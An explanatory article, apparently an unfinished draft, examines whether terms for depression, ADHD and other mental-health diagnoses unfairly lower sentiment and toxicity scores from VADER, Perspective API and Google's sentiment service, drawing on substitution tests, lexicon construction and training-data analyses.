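# Depression, attention deficit disorder and other diagnosis terms in automated text scoring: stigma or accurate negative content?

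## What text-scoring tools measure and what stigma means

Sentiment analysis automatically rates how positive or negative a text is. A program takes in a review, forum post or news story and returns a sentiment score, which may be a label such as "negative" or a number, often between −1 and 1. Related programs return a toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, abusive or hateful. Both scores often get worse when a sentence contains a diagnosis term, which is a word or phrase that names a mental or developmental condition, such as depression, schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

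Some researchers take such a drop as evidence of bias against people with these conditions. But depression is an unpleasant thing to have, and a low score for the word may only reflect ordinary usage. Or the tool may simply measure badly. Four sentences help to keep these readings apart:

- "I have depression and a garden"
- "My depression is in remission"
- "I lost my job because of my depression"
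- "People with depression are dangerous"

The first sentence mentions an illness in passing, the second is good news, and the third is bad news. Only the fourth is hostile to people. A tool could still give all four a negative score, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell which one belonged to the hostile sentence.

### Sentiment and toxicity

A sentiment score usually sums up the overall tone of a text. Targeted sentiment is the attitude a text expresses towards one named thing or person. In "I lost my job because of my depression", the overall tone is bleak, but the speaker shows no hostility to anyone.

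The best-known toxicity tool is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. The job-loss sentence is sad but hardly toxic by that definition. "People with depression are dangerous" is a harder case because it contains no insults or swear words, so a tool that responds mainly to crude language could give it a low score.

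Toxicity scores are less exact than they look. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's 0-to-1 score corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of annotators who would call it toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a comment is twice as toxic as one at 0.4. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a data set in which half the texts were toxic, a balance that no real forum has. Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it, so "People with depression are dangerous" gets the same score whether the writer believes it or is answering a question about common myths.

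### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

Three kinds of tool produce these scores. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) treats them as successive generations, although researchers still run all three side by side.

The oldest kind of text-scoring tool uses a rated word list. Some lists only sort words into positive and negative. Others give each word a valence, a number for how pleasant or unpleasant people rate it when they see it alone. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a widely used list of the second kind, for which ten people rated each entry from −4 to +4; "great" scored 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The VADER program looks up the words of a text, combines their ratings and applies a few rules of grammar.

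Suppose, to use invented figures, that a word list scores "depression" at −2, "lost" at −1 and "dangerous" at −2, and has no entry for "garden", "remission" or "job". Adding the scores for each of the four sentences gives −2 for the one about the garden, −2 for the one about remission, −3 for the one about the lost job and −4 for the one claiming danger. The hostile sentence scores lowest, but only because it also contains "dangerous". The good news of the remission doesn't affect the score.

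The second kind is the trained classifier. Its developers collect texts with labels such as "positive" or "toxic", and a program adjusts itself until its output matches the labels. Many current classifiers build on an encoder model, such as BERT, which turns text into numbers for other programs to use. Because these models use word order and context, a classifier could in principle learn that "in remission" changes the meaning of the words before it. But if most training texts that mention depression have negative labels, the classifier may learn to give a new sentence a lower score for that word alone.

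Much depends on where the labels came from, and sometimes they come from other software. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) trained one of their classifiers on 143,903 tweets about Covid-19 that another program had labelled for sentiment. Any fault in the older tool can pass into the newer one this way. Perspective has had a similar role on a larger scale. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used it to label data, filter language models' training text, and then grade the finished models.

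The third kind of tool is a large language model, which a researcher simply asks for a rating. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) prompted the model to label a sentence negative, neutral or positive. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) asked for a number from 0 to 1. A longer prompt can include definitions, rules for borderline cases and worked examples, so two studies that use the same model may in effect be using different instruments.

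Li and colleagues compared word lists, trained classifiers and language models on health text. Five experts labelled 400 posts from two British online communities for people with lung conditions, and the majority label was treated as correct. Language models given the experts' written rules in their prompts matched that label on 81 to 89 percent of posts, compared with 48 to 72 percent for the word lists and trained classifiers. The gap is large, and stronger models have since replaced those in the study. But the word lists and classifiers had no access to the rules, and the experts themselves agreed only moderately. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a tool handles diagnosis terms, because a tool that is right about nine posts in ten could still make most of its errors on posts that name a particular illness.

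Studies also use different cutoffs to turn scores into labels. Li and colleagues counted word-list scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, while *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* counted a VADER score of 0.05 or more as positive. A score of 0.07 would therefore be neutral under the first rule but positive under the second. As a result, a small drop caused by a diagnosis term can change a post's label in one study but not in another.

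### Where the scores have consequences

Comment moderation is the use that affects writers most directly. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. After that, Perspective's scores will still affect the data sets and language models that developers have already filtered with them.

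Opinion researchers use sentiment scores to track public attitudes, for example to political parties on social media. If a diagnosis term lowers the score by itself, the scores of posts about mental health services will make public attitudes to those services look more negative than they are. The problem is worse for health researchers, because the texts they study are full of diagnosis terms. A difference in scores between a depression forum and an asthma forum, for example, could come from the names of the illnesses rather than the mood of the posts.

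There is less evidence about hiring. *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, by Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, lists matching applicants to jobs among the uses of language technology, but such matching does not have to involve a sentiment score.

### What counts as stigma

In everyday speech, stigma means a mark of disgrace. *Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) gave a stricter sociological definition that much of the later research follows. Under this definition, stigma exists when several things occur together: people label a human difference, link the label to a negative stereotype and separate "us" from "them", and the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination. Those who do the labelling must also have the social, economic or political power to bring about these consequences.

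They deliberately chose the word "label" over "condition" or "attribute" because other people attach a label, and it may or may not be valid. A diagnosis term in a sentence is a label, and three of the four example sentences contain no other component of stigma. "People with depression are dangerous" adds a stereotype and treats the labelled people as a separate group. On a strict reading, even this sentence is only part of stigma, because a text can express stigma but no single sentence can take away a person's job or standing.

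Researchers also sort stigma by where it is found. In the National Academies' *Ending Discrimination Against People with Mental and Substance Use Disorders* (2016), an American expert committee distinguished three types:

- Public stigma is the prejudice of the general population or of groups within it. In one national survey of American adults, 81 percent saw children with depression as dangerous to themselves or others, and 33 percent saw children with ADHD as dangerous.
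- Self-stigma arises when people with a condition apply such beliefs to themselves, with a loss of self-esteem and sometimes of the will to look for work or treatment.
- Structural stigma lies in laws and institutions. Reviews of American state law found limits on the rights of people with mental illness to vote, marry, serve on a jury, hold office or keep custody of their children.

The 81 percent figure needs careful interpretation because it combines danger to others with danger to oneself, and depression does raise the risk of suicide. For violence, the National Academies cite a review that found a higher relative risk among people with mental illness but a very small absolute risk. The statement "People with depression are dangerous" presents that risk as a trait of everyone with the diagnosis.

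Under Link and Phelan's condition about power, it matters how a score is used. A score that stays on a researcher's computer takes nothing away from anyone. But a publisher might hold back every comment above a certain toxicity score. If comments that mention mental illness score higher, people who write about their own illness are then partly shut out of the discussion, whatever the reason for the higher scores. Hutchinson and colleagues warn of this outcome. It would come close to structural stigma even if nobody at the publisher or among the tool's developers was hostile.

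### Three sources of a low score

A tool may give a sentence a low score because the sentence contains a word with an unpleasant meaning, reports a bad event, or expresses hostility toward people. The four sentences differ in which of these reasons apply.

| Sentence | Meaning of "depression" | What the sentence reports | Attitude to people with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have depression and a garden" | unpleasant | an illness and a garden | none expressed |
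| "My depression is in remission" | unpleasant | an improvement | none expressed |
| "I lost my job because of my depression" | unpleasant | a job loss | none expressed |
| "People with depression are dangerous" | unpleasant | no event | hostile |

A negative score for the sentence about the lost job is accurate if the task is to rate overall tone. Scoring the remission sentence as negative is an error on almost any view. Reasonable people might rate the garden sentence neutral or slightly negative.

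The speaker in the job-loss sentence may have been too ill to work, or the employer may have dismissed a capable worker on learning of the diagnosis. In the second case, the speaker is reporting stigma they experienced, and a tool that flagged the sentence as stigmatising would penalise the victim's account. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), Baes and colleagues distinguished expressed from experienced stigma and found no reliable association between a text's sentiment label and the presence of stigma.

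### The substitution test

Most studies of diagnosis terms rely on a substitution test. The researcher changes only one word or phrase in a sentence and records the score shift, which is the score with the diagnosis term minus the score without it. If "I have depression and a garden" scored −0.4 and "I have a bicycle and a garden" scored 0.1, the shift would be −0.5. The term made the score worse if the shift is negative for sentiment or positive for toxicity.

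In examples that Hutchinson and colleagues took from Perspective, "I am a person" scored 0.08 for toxicity and "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62, which is 0.54 higher. The difference is only 0.18 when the comparison is "I am a deaf person", which scored 0.44. This smaller difference is closer to the effect of mentioning mental illness in particular, because the larger one also includes any effect of mentioning a disability. Because much of the result depends on the comparison, some researchers prefer to use a matched condition, meaning a health condition with a similar burden but less stigma.

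A 1987 psychology experiment used a similar test. As Link and Phelan recount, Link and others gave people a vignette, a short description of a fictitious person. A random half of the vignettes called the person a former mental patient, and the other half called the person a former back-pain patient. The experimenters also asked each participant how dangerous mental patients are in general. The belief that they are dangerous strongly predicted rejection of the person among participants who read about a former mental patient, but not among those who read about a former back-pain patient. Measuring this belief allowed the experimenters to connect the label's effect to a stereotype. Text-scoring tools provide no such second measurement, so a score shift shows that the term changed the score but not why.

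A substitution test can produce a smaller shift for a stigmatizing sentence than for a harmless one. If "People with depression are dangerous" becomes "People with asthma are dangerous", the hostile part stays the same. Both versions may get the same low score, for a shift of zero, although the original expresses stigma. "I have depression and a garden" expresses no stigma but may produce a large shift. The test isolates the term's contribution to the score, but a sentence's hostility often lies in the words that the test holds constant. Later work on audits therefore needs evidence beyond the shift to separate the causes.

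### Two problems of wording

"Depression" can also mean a long economic slump or, in weather reports, an area of low pressure. A word list has a single rating for all these meanings, and people who rate the word alone may have any of them in mind. Hutto and Gilbert give the simpler example of "catch", which is negative when it means a hidden problem in a contract and neutral when it means fish for sale at a market. A classifier trained on financial news may have learned "depression" mostly as the name of a slump, so its low score for a patient's post would have little to do with patients. Abbreviations cause the same problem. When Baes and colleagues collected texts about borderline personality disorder, they had to check their search results by hand for uses of "BPD" that meant something else.

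The American Psychiatric Association introduced the name "attention deficit disorder" in the third edition of its diagnostic manual in 1980 and replaced it with "attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder" (ADHD) in the 1987 revision. The World Health Organization's current classification, in force since 2022, also uses the newer name. Many people still use the old one, which can affect a score. A word list may rate "deficit" and "disorder" as negative but have no entry for "ADHD", in which case "I have attention deficit disorder and a garden" scores below "I have ADHD and a garden". Both sentences describe the same diagnosis, so the gap cannot come from an attitude to people who have it.

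## The VADER word list and the negative value of "depression"

Researchers still use VADER to score texts about mental illness. *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, a 2026 study of older and midlife adults on Bluesky and Reddit, used it as the main measure of how negative the posts were. VADER is also the easiest tool to examine, because anyone can look up the number behind each word, find out how people arrived at it, and see how the numbers add up to the final score.

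### How Hutto and Gilbert built the list

Hutto and Gilbert began with the vocabulary of three older word lists and added emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as "LOL", which gave them more than 9,000 candidates. They hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Raters had to score at least 80 percent on a college-level reading test and then 90 percent in a training session. Ten raters judged each candidate, without a surrounding sentence, on the scale from −4 to +4, with 0 for neutral.

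Hutto and Gilbert then dropped every candidate that had an average rating of exactly zero or on which the raters disagreed widely (a standard deviation of 2.5 or more). The published list has 7,517 entries, about 4,200 of them negative and 3,300 positive. A word can therefore be missing because the raters found it neutral, because they disagreed about it, or because nobody proposed it. The last reason is likely to affect medical abbreviations such as "ADHD", which are neither slang nor expressions of feeling.

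Hutto and Gilbert asked raters for the value that "most other people" would choose for a word, rather than their own reaction to it. In pilot runs, this wording made the raters agree more closely and did not significantly change the average ratings. Hutto and Gilbert also paid a bonus to raters who stayed close to the group average on at least 20 of 25 items, and discarded a rater's whole batch if the ratings for test items were too far from their known values.

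This is a sensible way to find out what a word conventionally means, but it has a drawback for diagnosis terms. A rater who saw depression as an ordinary illness but believed that most people fear it had a financial reason to enter the lower rating. The pilot result is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns words in general, and a person's own view is more likely to differ from their guess about everyone else's for "schizophrenia" than for "horrible".

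The rule about disagreement would not exclude "depression" if raters were split over whether the word is neutral or negative. Suppose five raters take it as the neutral name of a condition and choose 0, while the other five choose −4. The standard deviation is then only about 2, so the word stays in the list at −2, a value that none of the ten chose. The standard deviation could reach 2.5 only if some raters found the word positive. The published file records the spread and the ten individual ratings for each word, but the program uses only the word and its average, according to the software's documentation, vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*.

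### From word values to a score

To score a sentence, VADER adds up the values of its words to get a total, x, and converts the total to a number between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

The table applies this to three sentences about the garden. The word values illustrate the arithmetic and are not copied from the list. Words without a stated value count as zero.

| Sentence | Illustrative word values | x | Score |
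|---|---|---|---|
| "I have depression and a garden" | depression −2 | −2 | −0.46 |
| "I have attention deficit disorder and a garden" | deficit −1.5, disorder −1.5 | −3 | −0.61 |
| "I have ADHD and a garden" | no entry for ADHD | 0 | 0.00 |

With these values, one condition scores −0.61 under its old name and 0.00 under its current abbreviation. The size of the gap depends on the entries, but it arises because VADER's list consists of single words and has no value for "attention deficit disorder" as a whole. The program adds any values it has for "attention", "deficit" and "disorder", and looks up "ADHD" separately, so the two names could get the same score only by coincidence. Long names are at a particular disadvantage because two mildly negative words can together score lower than one strongly negative word.

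The people who rated "deficit" may well have been thinking of a government budget. So researchers who find a large score shift for "attention deficit disorder" should repeat the test with "ADHD" before drawing any conclusion about the condition.

A single mildly negative word can make VADER label an otherwise neutral sentence negative. Hutto and Gilbert count a sentence score of −0.05 or below as negative, and one word with a value of −0.2 produces a score of −0.052. If eight of the ten raters call a diagnosis term neutral and two rate it −1, its average is −0.2, and VADER labels every otherwise neutral sentence that contains it negative.

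Under the formula, a word's effect on the score also depends on the rest of the sentence. A word worth −2 lowers a neutral sentence's score by 0.46. In a sentence whose other words already total −3, the same word lowers the score by only 0.18, from −0.61 to −0.79. A substitution test will therefore show a larger effect with mostly neutral sentences than with sad ones, even though the word's value is the same. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) report in *Automated Ableism* that clinical terms lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, a figure that depends partly on their choice of sentences.

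### How far context can change the score

VADER also adjusts word values for context. To find patterns that strengthen, weaken or reverse a feeling, Hutto and Gilbert had two experts read 800 tweets closely, then tested several patterns by having 30 paid raters score edited tweets. An intensifier such as "extremely" moves a word's value 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "marginally" moves it towards zero. If "depressed" had an illustrative value of −2, "extremely" would change the score of "I am depressed" from −0.46 to −0.51 and "marginally" would change it to −0.40, neither of which is close to changing the label.

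The rule for "but" has a larger effect. VADER halves the values of words before "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5, on the theory that the second part of the sentence carries the main message. "I have a garden, but I have depression" scores −0.61, while "I have depression, but I have a garden" scores −0.25. Most readers would agree that the second speaker sounds more cheerful, so the rule captures a real difference in tone.

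VADER checks the three words before each scored word and reverses the sign of the score if it finds "not" or a similar word. Hutto and Gilbert found that this catches nearly 90 percent of negation cases. "I don't have depression" becomes positive. "My depression is in remission" stays negative because it contains no negation and the good news comes after the diagnosis term.

Because of the three-word limit, a sentence that rejects stigma can get the same score as one that expresses it. In "I don't think people with depression are dangerous", the word "don't" stands four words before "depression" and six before "dangerous", so the rule applies to neither. With each negative word valued at −2, the sentence scores −0.72, the same as "People with depression are dangerous". "People with depression are not dangerous" scores higher because the rule reverses "dangerous", but "depression" still lowers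 the score.

Some users leave out these rules. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, added only the word list to its content-analysis system, as it explains in *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM*. In that version, "I have depression" and "I don't have depression" get the same score.

In Hutto and Gilbert's own tests on tweets, VADER reached 0.96 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while individual human raters reached 0.84. Results on texts about mental health are less impressive. For *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024), one researcher labelled 200 Reddit posts by hand. VADER got 69 percent right, and a classifier built on an encoder model and trained on tweets got 66 percent. But VADER more often mistook positive posts for negative ones or the reverse, whereas the classifier's typical error was to call a post neutral. The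 researchers considered reversals worse, so they chose the classifier. With 200 posts and one annotator, the three-point difference means little, but VADER's reversals are what one would expect from a fixed word list.

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) isolated this weakness with 480 short texts, some of which convey an emotion without naming it, while others are neutral counterparts. VADER gave six of the eight emotions the wrong sign. The typical text about amazement scored −0.45, and the typical text about grief scored slightly above zero. The scores reflected the topics of the stories, through words like "death" and "withdrawal", rather than how the people in them felt. These texts are deliberately hard for a word list, and ordinary posts contain plenty of emotional words that VADER can use. But a diagnosis term like "depression" also names a topic, and people can mention it in any mood.

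### The case that the negative value is accurate

None of this shows that a negative value for "depression" is wrong. Depression brings misery, lost sleep and lost interest in life, and for some people it ends in suicide. The raters scored the word on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a rater who chose the middle would seem to have misunderstood it. People also rate "cancer" and "earthquake" as unpleasant, but that doesn't mean they dislike cancer patients or earthquake survivors.

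Giving "depression" a value of zero would also cause errors. "My depression is back" is bad news, and "depression" may be the only word in it that a word list could score as negative. If a developer removed the entry to protect patients from low scores, VADER would rate that sentence neutral, and a researcher looking for people in distress would miss it. With the entry in place, VADER gives "My depression is in remission" the same negative score as "My depression is back". No single value for the word can be right for both sentences, so the error on the remission sentence is a limit of word lists in general and not evidence of prejudice in VADER's list.

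Independent ratings can help check whether VADER's unusual instructions affected its scores. Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published valence ratings for 13,915 English words in 2013. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) says that 1,827 US residents rated words by how they felt, from 1 (extremely unhappy or despairing) to 9 (extremely happy or hopeful). They did not have to guess what others would answer.

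A third set, Mohammad's *NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, comes from the National Research Council of Canada. The current version, 2.1, appeared in March 2025 and covers about 55,000 English terms on a scale from −1 to 1. The first version, from 2018, covered about 20,000 words on a scale from 0 to 1. For that version, Mohammad used best–worst scaling, in which people see a few words at a time and pick the most and the least pleasant, so they never have to decide whether a word deserves a −2 or a −3.

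The three lists differ in their raters, scales and questions, so a low rating for a diagnosis term in all three could hardly come from VADER's bonus payments or its instruction to think of other people. Anyone who uses VADER on health texts can compare the lists term by term. A strongly negative VADER rating would be suspect if the same term were near the middle of the scale in the other two lists.

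Newspaper usage also supports the argument. Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, looked at the words that surround "depression" in the New York Times. These were more negative and emotionally intense in texts about mental health than in texts about the economy. The economic sense therefore can't fully explain why "depression" appears near negative words, and the word is also unpleasant when it refers to the illness.

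### What a word rating cannot settle

Agreement between the lists would rule out a quirk of one rating procedure, but it can't rule out a prejudice shared by the raters of all three. Most adults in the American survey that the National Academies cite saw children with depression as a danger to themselves or others, and Mechanical Turk workers and the volunteers in other rating studies come from much the same population. One rater may give "depression" a −3 because of a friend's suffering, while another may give it the same score because depressed people seem frightening. The newspaper evidence can't separate these reasons either, since "suffering" and "violent" are both negative and intense, and either could raise the severity of the text around a diagnosis.

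Who rates the words also matters. In a doctoral thesis on how people respond to emotional words, Imbault (2019) found that people with depressive symptoms gave more muted ratings than others and were unable to take the perspective of someone without depression. VADER's raters earned their bonus through a very similar task, predicting other people's answers. If the finding carries over, raters with depressive symptoms were more likely to miss the bonus or have their batches thrown out, and the list reflects their view of the word "depression" less than other raters' views. This is a conjecture, because Imbault studied emotional words in general, not diagnosis terms specifically.

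The more important reply is that the rating is accurate but doesn't show an attitude towards people with depression. People who rate "depression" as unpleasant are rating the condition and have expressed no view on anyone who has it. The word gives "My neighbour has depression" a negative score, which a researcher collecting sentences about neighbours may then read as an attitude towards this neighbour. The ratings don't support that step from overall tone to targeted sentiment, and VADER does not detect that the sentence is about a neighbour.

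The low score is no evidence that the writer thinks badly of the neighbour, and for the same reason it is weak evidence that VADER is prejudiced against people with depression. The program would lower the score of "My neighbour has a burst pipe" in the same way if "burst" had a negative value. The score can still cause harm when someone uses it as a measure of attitudes, for instance to rank comments or decide which posts others see.

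One practical response is to measure how much the word itself contributes to the score. *Infodemiological Examination of Personal and Commercial Tweets About Cannabidiol* did this for tweets about a cannabis extract that people take for various illnesses. The researchers suspected that terms such as "pain", "stress" and "cancer" would lower the scores of otherwise favourable tweets, so they ran VADER with and without the medical terms and tested whether the averages differed. The same check would suit the study of older adults' posts on Bluesky and Reddit. People with depression presumably write the word more often than others, so scoring the posts again without the diagnosis terms would show how much of any difference between the groups comes from those terms.

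### How the terms have changed since 1970

A fixed rating also assumes that a word's meaning does not change. Pisl and colleagues tested this assumption on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million New York Times articles published between 1970 and 2023. They removed the phrase "Great Depression", then took the five words before and the five words after each remaining use of "depression". Their measure, semantic severity, combines how negative and how emotionally intense these surrounding words are, according to ratings by Warriner and colleagues.

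The severity of "depression" averaged 7.82 over the period and rose by roughly 0.2 points. "Anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant change. Pisl and colleagues then built an index of how closely each text resembled writing about mental health, based on words such as "therapy" and "diagnosis". Once they took this index into account, the rise in "depression" was no longer significant, and within mental health texts alone there was no rise. The newspaper had begun to use the word more often for the illness and less often for other things, but it had not begun to describe the illness in darker terms.

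By contrast, names of specific disorders, such as schizophrenia and autism, became slightly less severe as a group, while general terms such as "mental illness" stayed level. The group decline did not appear in individual diagnoses. Of the 19 specific terms common enough to examine alone, 18 showed no change and one rose. Pisl and colleagues suggest that the mix of diagnoses has changed. Milder diagnoses that came into use after 1970, such as ADHD, may have joined the older, more severe ones, or journalists may now write more about conditions that many readers have. Neither explanation would mean that public feeling about schizophrenia has softened.

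The method has limits that matter for any claim about stigma. Pisl and colleagues applied ratings from 2013 to the neighbours of a word in every year, so the measure detects changes in which words journalists used, but not in how readers felt about those words in 1975. Many neighbours may also have no rating. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, the same ratings covered 83 percent of the words around "mental illness" in psychology texts but only 48 percent in general texts. The trends are also small enough for the choice of texts to reverse them. The severity of "worry" rose in the New York Times, but an earlier study of a broader American collection found that it fell.

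VADER can't account for even well-established changes in how words are used. It gives "depression" the same value in a 1975 report on a recession and a 2023 article on therapy. Pisl and colleagues note that the words "depression" and "anxiety" have become about four times as frequent since the 1970s. A researcher who ran VADER on news from this period could therefore find that it had grown more negative simply because journalists now mention these conditions more often, including in articles that encourage people to seek help.

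## Google's toxicity and sentiment services, tested in 2020

Perspective and Google's commercial sentiment service, unlike VADER, return only a score, so an outsider has to send many sentences and compare the results. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) did this for both services and was the first detailed test of how they score phrases about disability. All six authors worked at Google, which owns both services.

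### The design of the test

Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 random Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced one pronoun in each with a phrase such as "a person with depression", and recorded how the score changed. They used language guidelines from three American organisations to sort 56 phrases for people with disabilities into 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended ones. The recommended phrases include "a person with schizophrenia" and "a person with ADHD". The non-recommended ones range from clumsy ("a sight deficient person") to insulting ("a cripple"). A toxicity tool should score insults higher, so a rise for the non-recommended phrases partly shows that the tool works.

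The pronoun is an awkward baseline. Changing "He said he'd call" to "A person with depression said he'd call" makes the sentence longer and stranger, and it no longer refers to anyone in particular. Some of the score shift may come from these changes rather than the diagnosis. Hutchinson and colleagues also tried the plain phrase "a person", which gives a rough estimate of how much these changes contribute.

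### Striking examples and small averages

The Perspective scores of 0.62 and 0.08 quoted earlier come from a longer set of examples at the start of the paper.

| Person or people mentioned | "I am ..." | "I will fight for ..." |
|---|---|---|
| with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| no condition named | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| tall | 0.03 | not tested |

A promise to fight for people with mental illnesses is supportive, yet it scored almost four times as high for toxicity as the same promise to people in general. The average increases for the Reddit sentences were much smaller, at 0.007 for recommended phrases and 0.057 for non-recommended ones. "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.54 higher than "I am a person", which is 77 times the average increase for recommended phrases.

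The choice of phrase is part of the explanation. Of all the recommended phrases, "a person with a mental illness" raised toxicity most, while several others lowered it slightly, and the average across all of them was 0.007. The paper's averages for recommended phrases don't support its statement that every category of disability is associated with some toxicity. The average for epilepsy, for example, is −0.01.

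The sentences differ too. In "I am a person with mental illness", little besides the term can affect the score, whereas a Reddit sentence may contain a dozen other words that do. As with VADER, a term also changes the score less when the rest of the sentence is already hostile. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) swapped the names of social groups in texts sent to five moderation services, and the swaps generally changed the scores of harmless texts more than those of hateful ones.

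An average can also hide large shifts in a few sentences. A mean rise of 0.02 could come from 1,000 sentences that each rise by 0.02, or from 40 that rise by 0.5 and 960 that don't change. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities*, published scores from Google's sentiment service for each sentence, which vary widely. A sentence about the parents of a child averaged −0.40 with clinical terms such as "depression", compared with −0.02 with ordinary adjectives such as "tall". But a sentence about a neighbour with a butterfly garden averaged 0.28 with the clinical terms and 0.18 with the adjectives.

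The averages better show how Perspective scored typical Reddit comments, because Hutchinson and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate a problem. The examples still matter because people introduce themselves on forums in short, plain sentences like these.

### What the mental-health phrases show

Across the four recommended mental-health phrases, toxicity rose by 0.02 and sentiment, scored from −1 to 1, fell by 0.03. The effects were larger for the non-recommended phrases, at 0.07 and −0.15, but there were only two, "an insane person" and "an emotionally disturbed person". Neither names a diagnosis, so the larger effects are weak evidence about diagnosis terms.

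The four recommended phrases had different average shifts. Hutchinson and colleagues charted each phrase in order of its average shift but did not print the numbers. Some phrases are the only recommended one in their category, so their values appear in the table of category averages. The figures below are estimates based on where the four phrases fall on the chart between those known values.

| Phrase | Toxicity shift | Sentiment shift |
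|---|---|---|
| "a person" | −0.02 to −0.01 | −0.03 to −0.02 |
| "a person with depression" | −0.02 to −0.01 | −0.09 to −0.06 |
| "a person with ADHD" | 0.00 to 0.02 | −0.02 to about 0 |
| "a person with schizophrenia" | 0.00 to 0.02 | −0.02 to about 0 |
| "a person with a mental illness" | above 0.04, the highest | near 0, the least negative |

"Depression" made sentences score as more negative than "a person" did, but no more toxic. That is the expected result if a tool has learned that depression is unpleasant without learning a bias against people who have it. "Mental illness" showed the opposite pattern, with the worst toxicity shift of any recommended phrase and the mildest sentiment shift. If both services had learned the same bias against people with mental illness, both scores would probably worsen together. But the services are separate products and may have been trained on quite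 different texts, so the mismatch doesn't rule out bias in either.

The result for ADHD is close to zero on both scales. Hutchinson and colleagues used only the abbreviation, so their test can't show how either service would have scored "attention deficit disorder".

"A person with a disability" lowered sentiment by 0.05, and so did "a person without a disability". An attitude to disabled people can't explain the second drop, so the service probably responded to the word "disability" or to the odd wording. The plain phrase "a person" also lowered sentiment by 0.02 or 0.03, which is nearly all of the average drop for the recommended mental-health phrases.

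### How training comments can make a diagnosis term look toxic

The paper also gives the encoder model BERT a fill-in-the-blank test and examines whether the data that developers use to build such tools could explain the shifts. Jigsaw released a large collection of online comments for a public competition in 2019, and people checked 405,000 of them for mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 1,030 (21 percent) were labeled toxic, compared with 8 percent of the whole collection.

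In other words, there was one toxic comment for every 11.5 harmless ones overall, but one for every 3.7 among those that mentioned mental illness. A mention roughly tripled the odds of a toxic label. A classifier can turn this pattern into a higher score for the term itself:

1. At the start of training, the classifier has no link between any word and toxicity. It scores a comment, and the training program adjusts it to bring the score closer to the human label.
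2. A toxic label pushes up the weight of the words in the comment, and a harmless label pushes it down. "Mental illness" gets more upward pushes than most words, relative to downward ones.
3. Swear words and insults predict the label better and take much of the weight. But "People with depression are dangerous" contains neither, so in comments like this one the classifier has to rely on the remaining words, including the diagnosis term.
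4. In a new sentence such as "I am a person with mental illness", the other words have almost no weight, so the term largely decides the score. Many harmless sentences of this kind in the training data would have brought its weight back down.

Jigsaw had already run into this problem with other words, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*. Users noticed that Perspective gave harmless comments high toxicity scores when they contained terms for race, religion or gender. An audit found that most training comments with these terms were correctly labeled toxic. The data contained too few harmless comments with the same terms.

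The mechanism is therefore well documented, but the skew is milder for mental illness, since almost four in five comments mentioning it were harmless. The skew also seems too small to explain the most striking example. If we treat Perspective's scores as probabilities, tripling the odds would raise "I am a person" from 0.08 to about 0.21, far below the example's 0.62. The rest of the increase may come from words that tend to accompany mentions of mental illness, how Perspective scales its scores, or training data that differed from the public collection.

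Hutchinson and colleagues also examined which words tend to accompany mentions of mental illness. They built a sample of 15,436 comments, half of which mentioned mental illness, and selected them so that half of each group was toxic and toxicity alone could not produce a difference. They measured how over-represented each word was in the comments that mentioned mental illness, on a scale where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant. "Homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2. A classifier that has learned to associate arguments about guns and homelessness with toxicity may also give a higher toxicity score to a term that often appears in them.

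The list also includes "help", which scored 9.7, and "treatment", which scored 9.6, both higher than "guns". The paper emphasizes that words about social problems had a higher average than words about treatment, 6.5 against 5.8, but without "homeless" both averages are about 5.8. People who commented on mental illness discussed care as well as crime, so the language around these terms is less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests.

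Hutchinson and colleagues call the training data a likely explanation, but they did not test this directly by training a classifier on better-balanced comments to see whether the shift disappeared.

They also did not sort the 1,030 toxic comments by what made them toxic, so the published figures don't show whether stigma explains Perspective's high score for "I am a person with mental illness." Some commenters may have attacked people with mental illness, others may have called a politician mentally ill, and others may have sworn about the cost of hospitals. Only the first group expresses stigma directly, but the second relies on it, because calling someone mentally ill is an insult only if mental illness is seen as shameful. If most of the toxic comments are of these two kinds, the score reflects other people's stigma but is applied to someone who has the illness. If most are of the third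 kind, the score reflects angry arguments about a public issue.

### What the scores could do to writers

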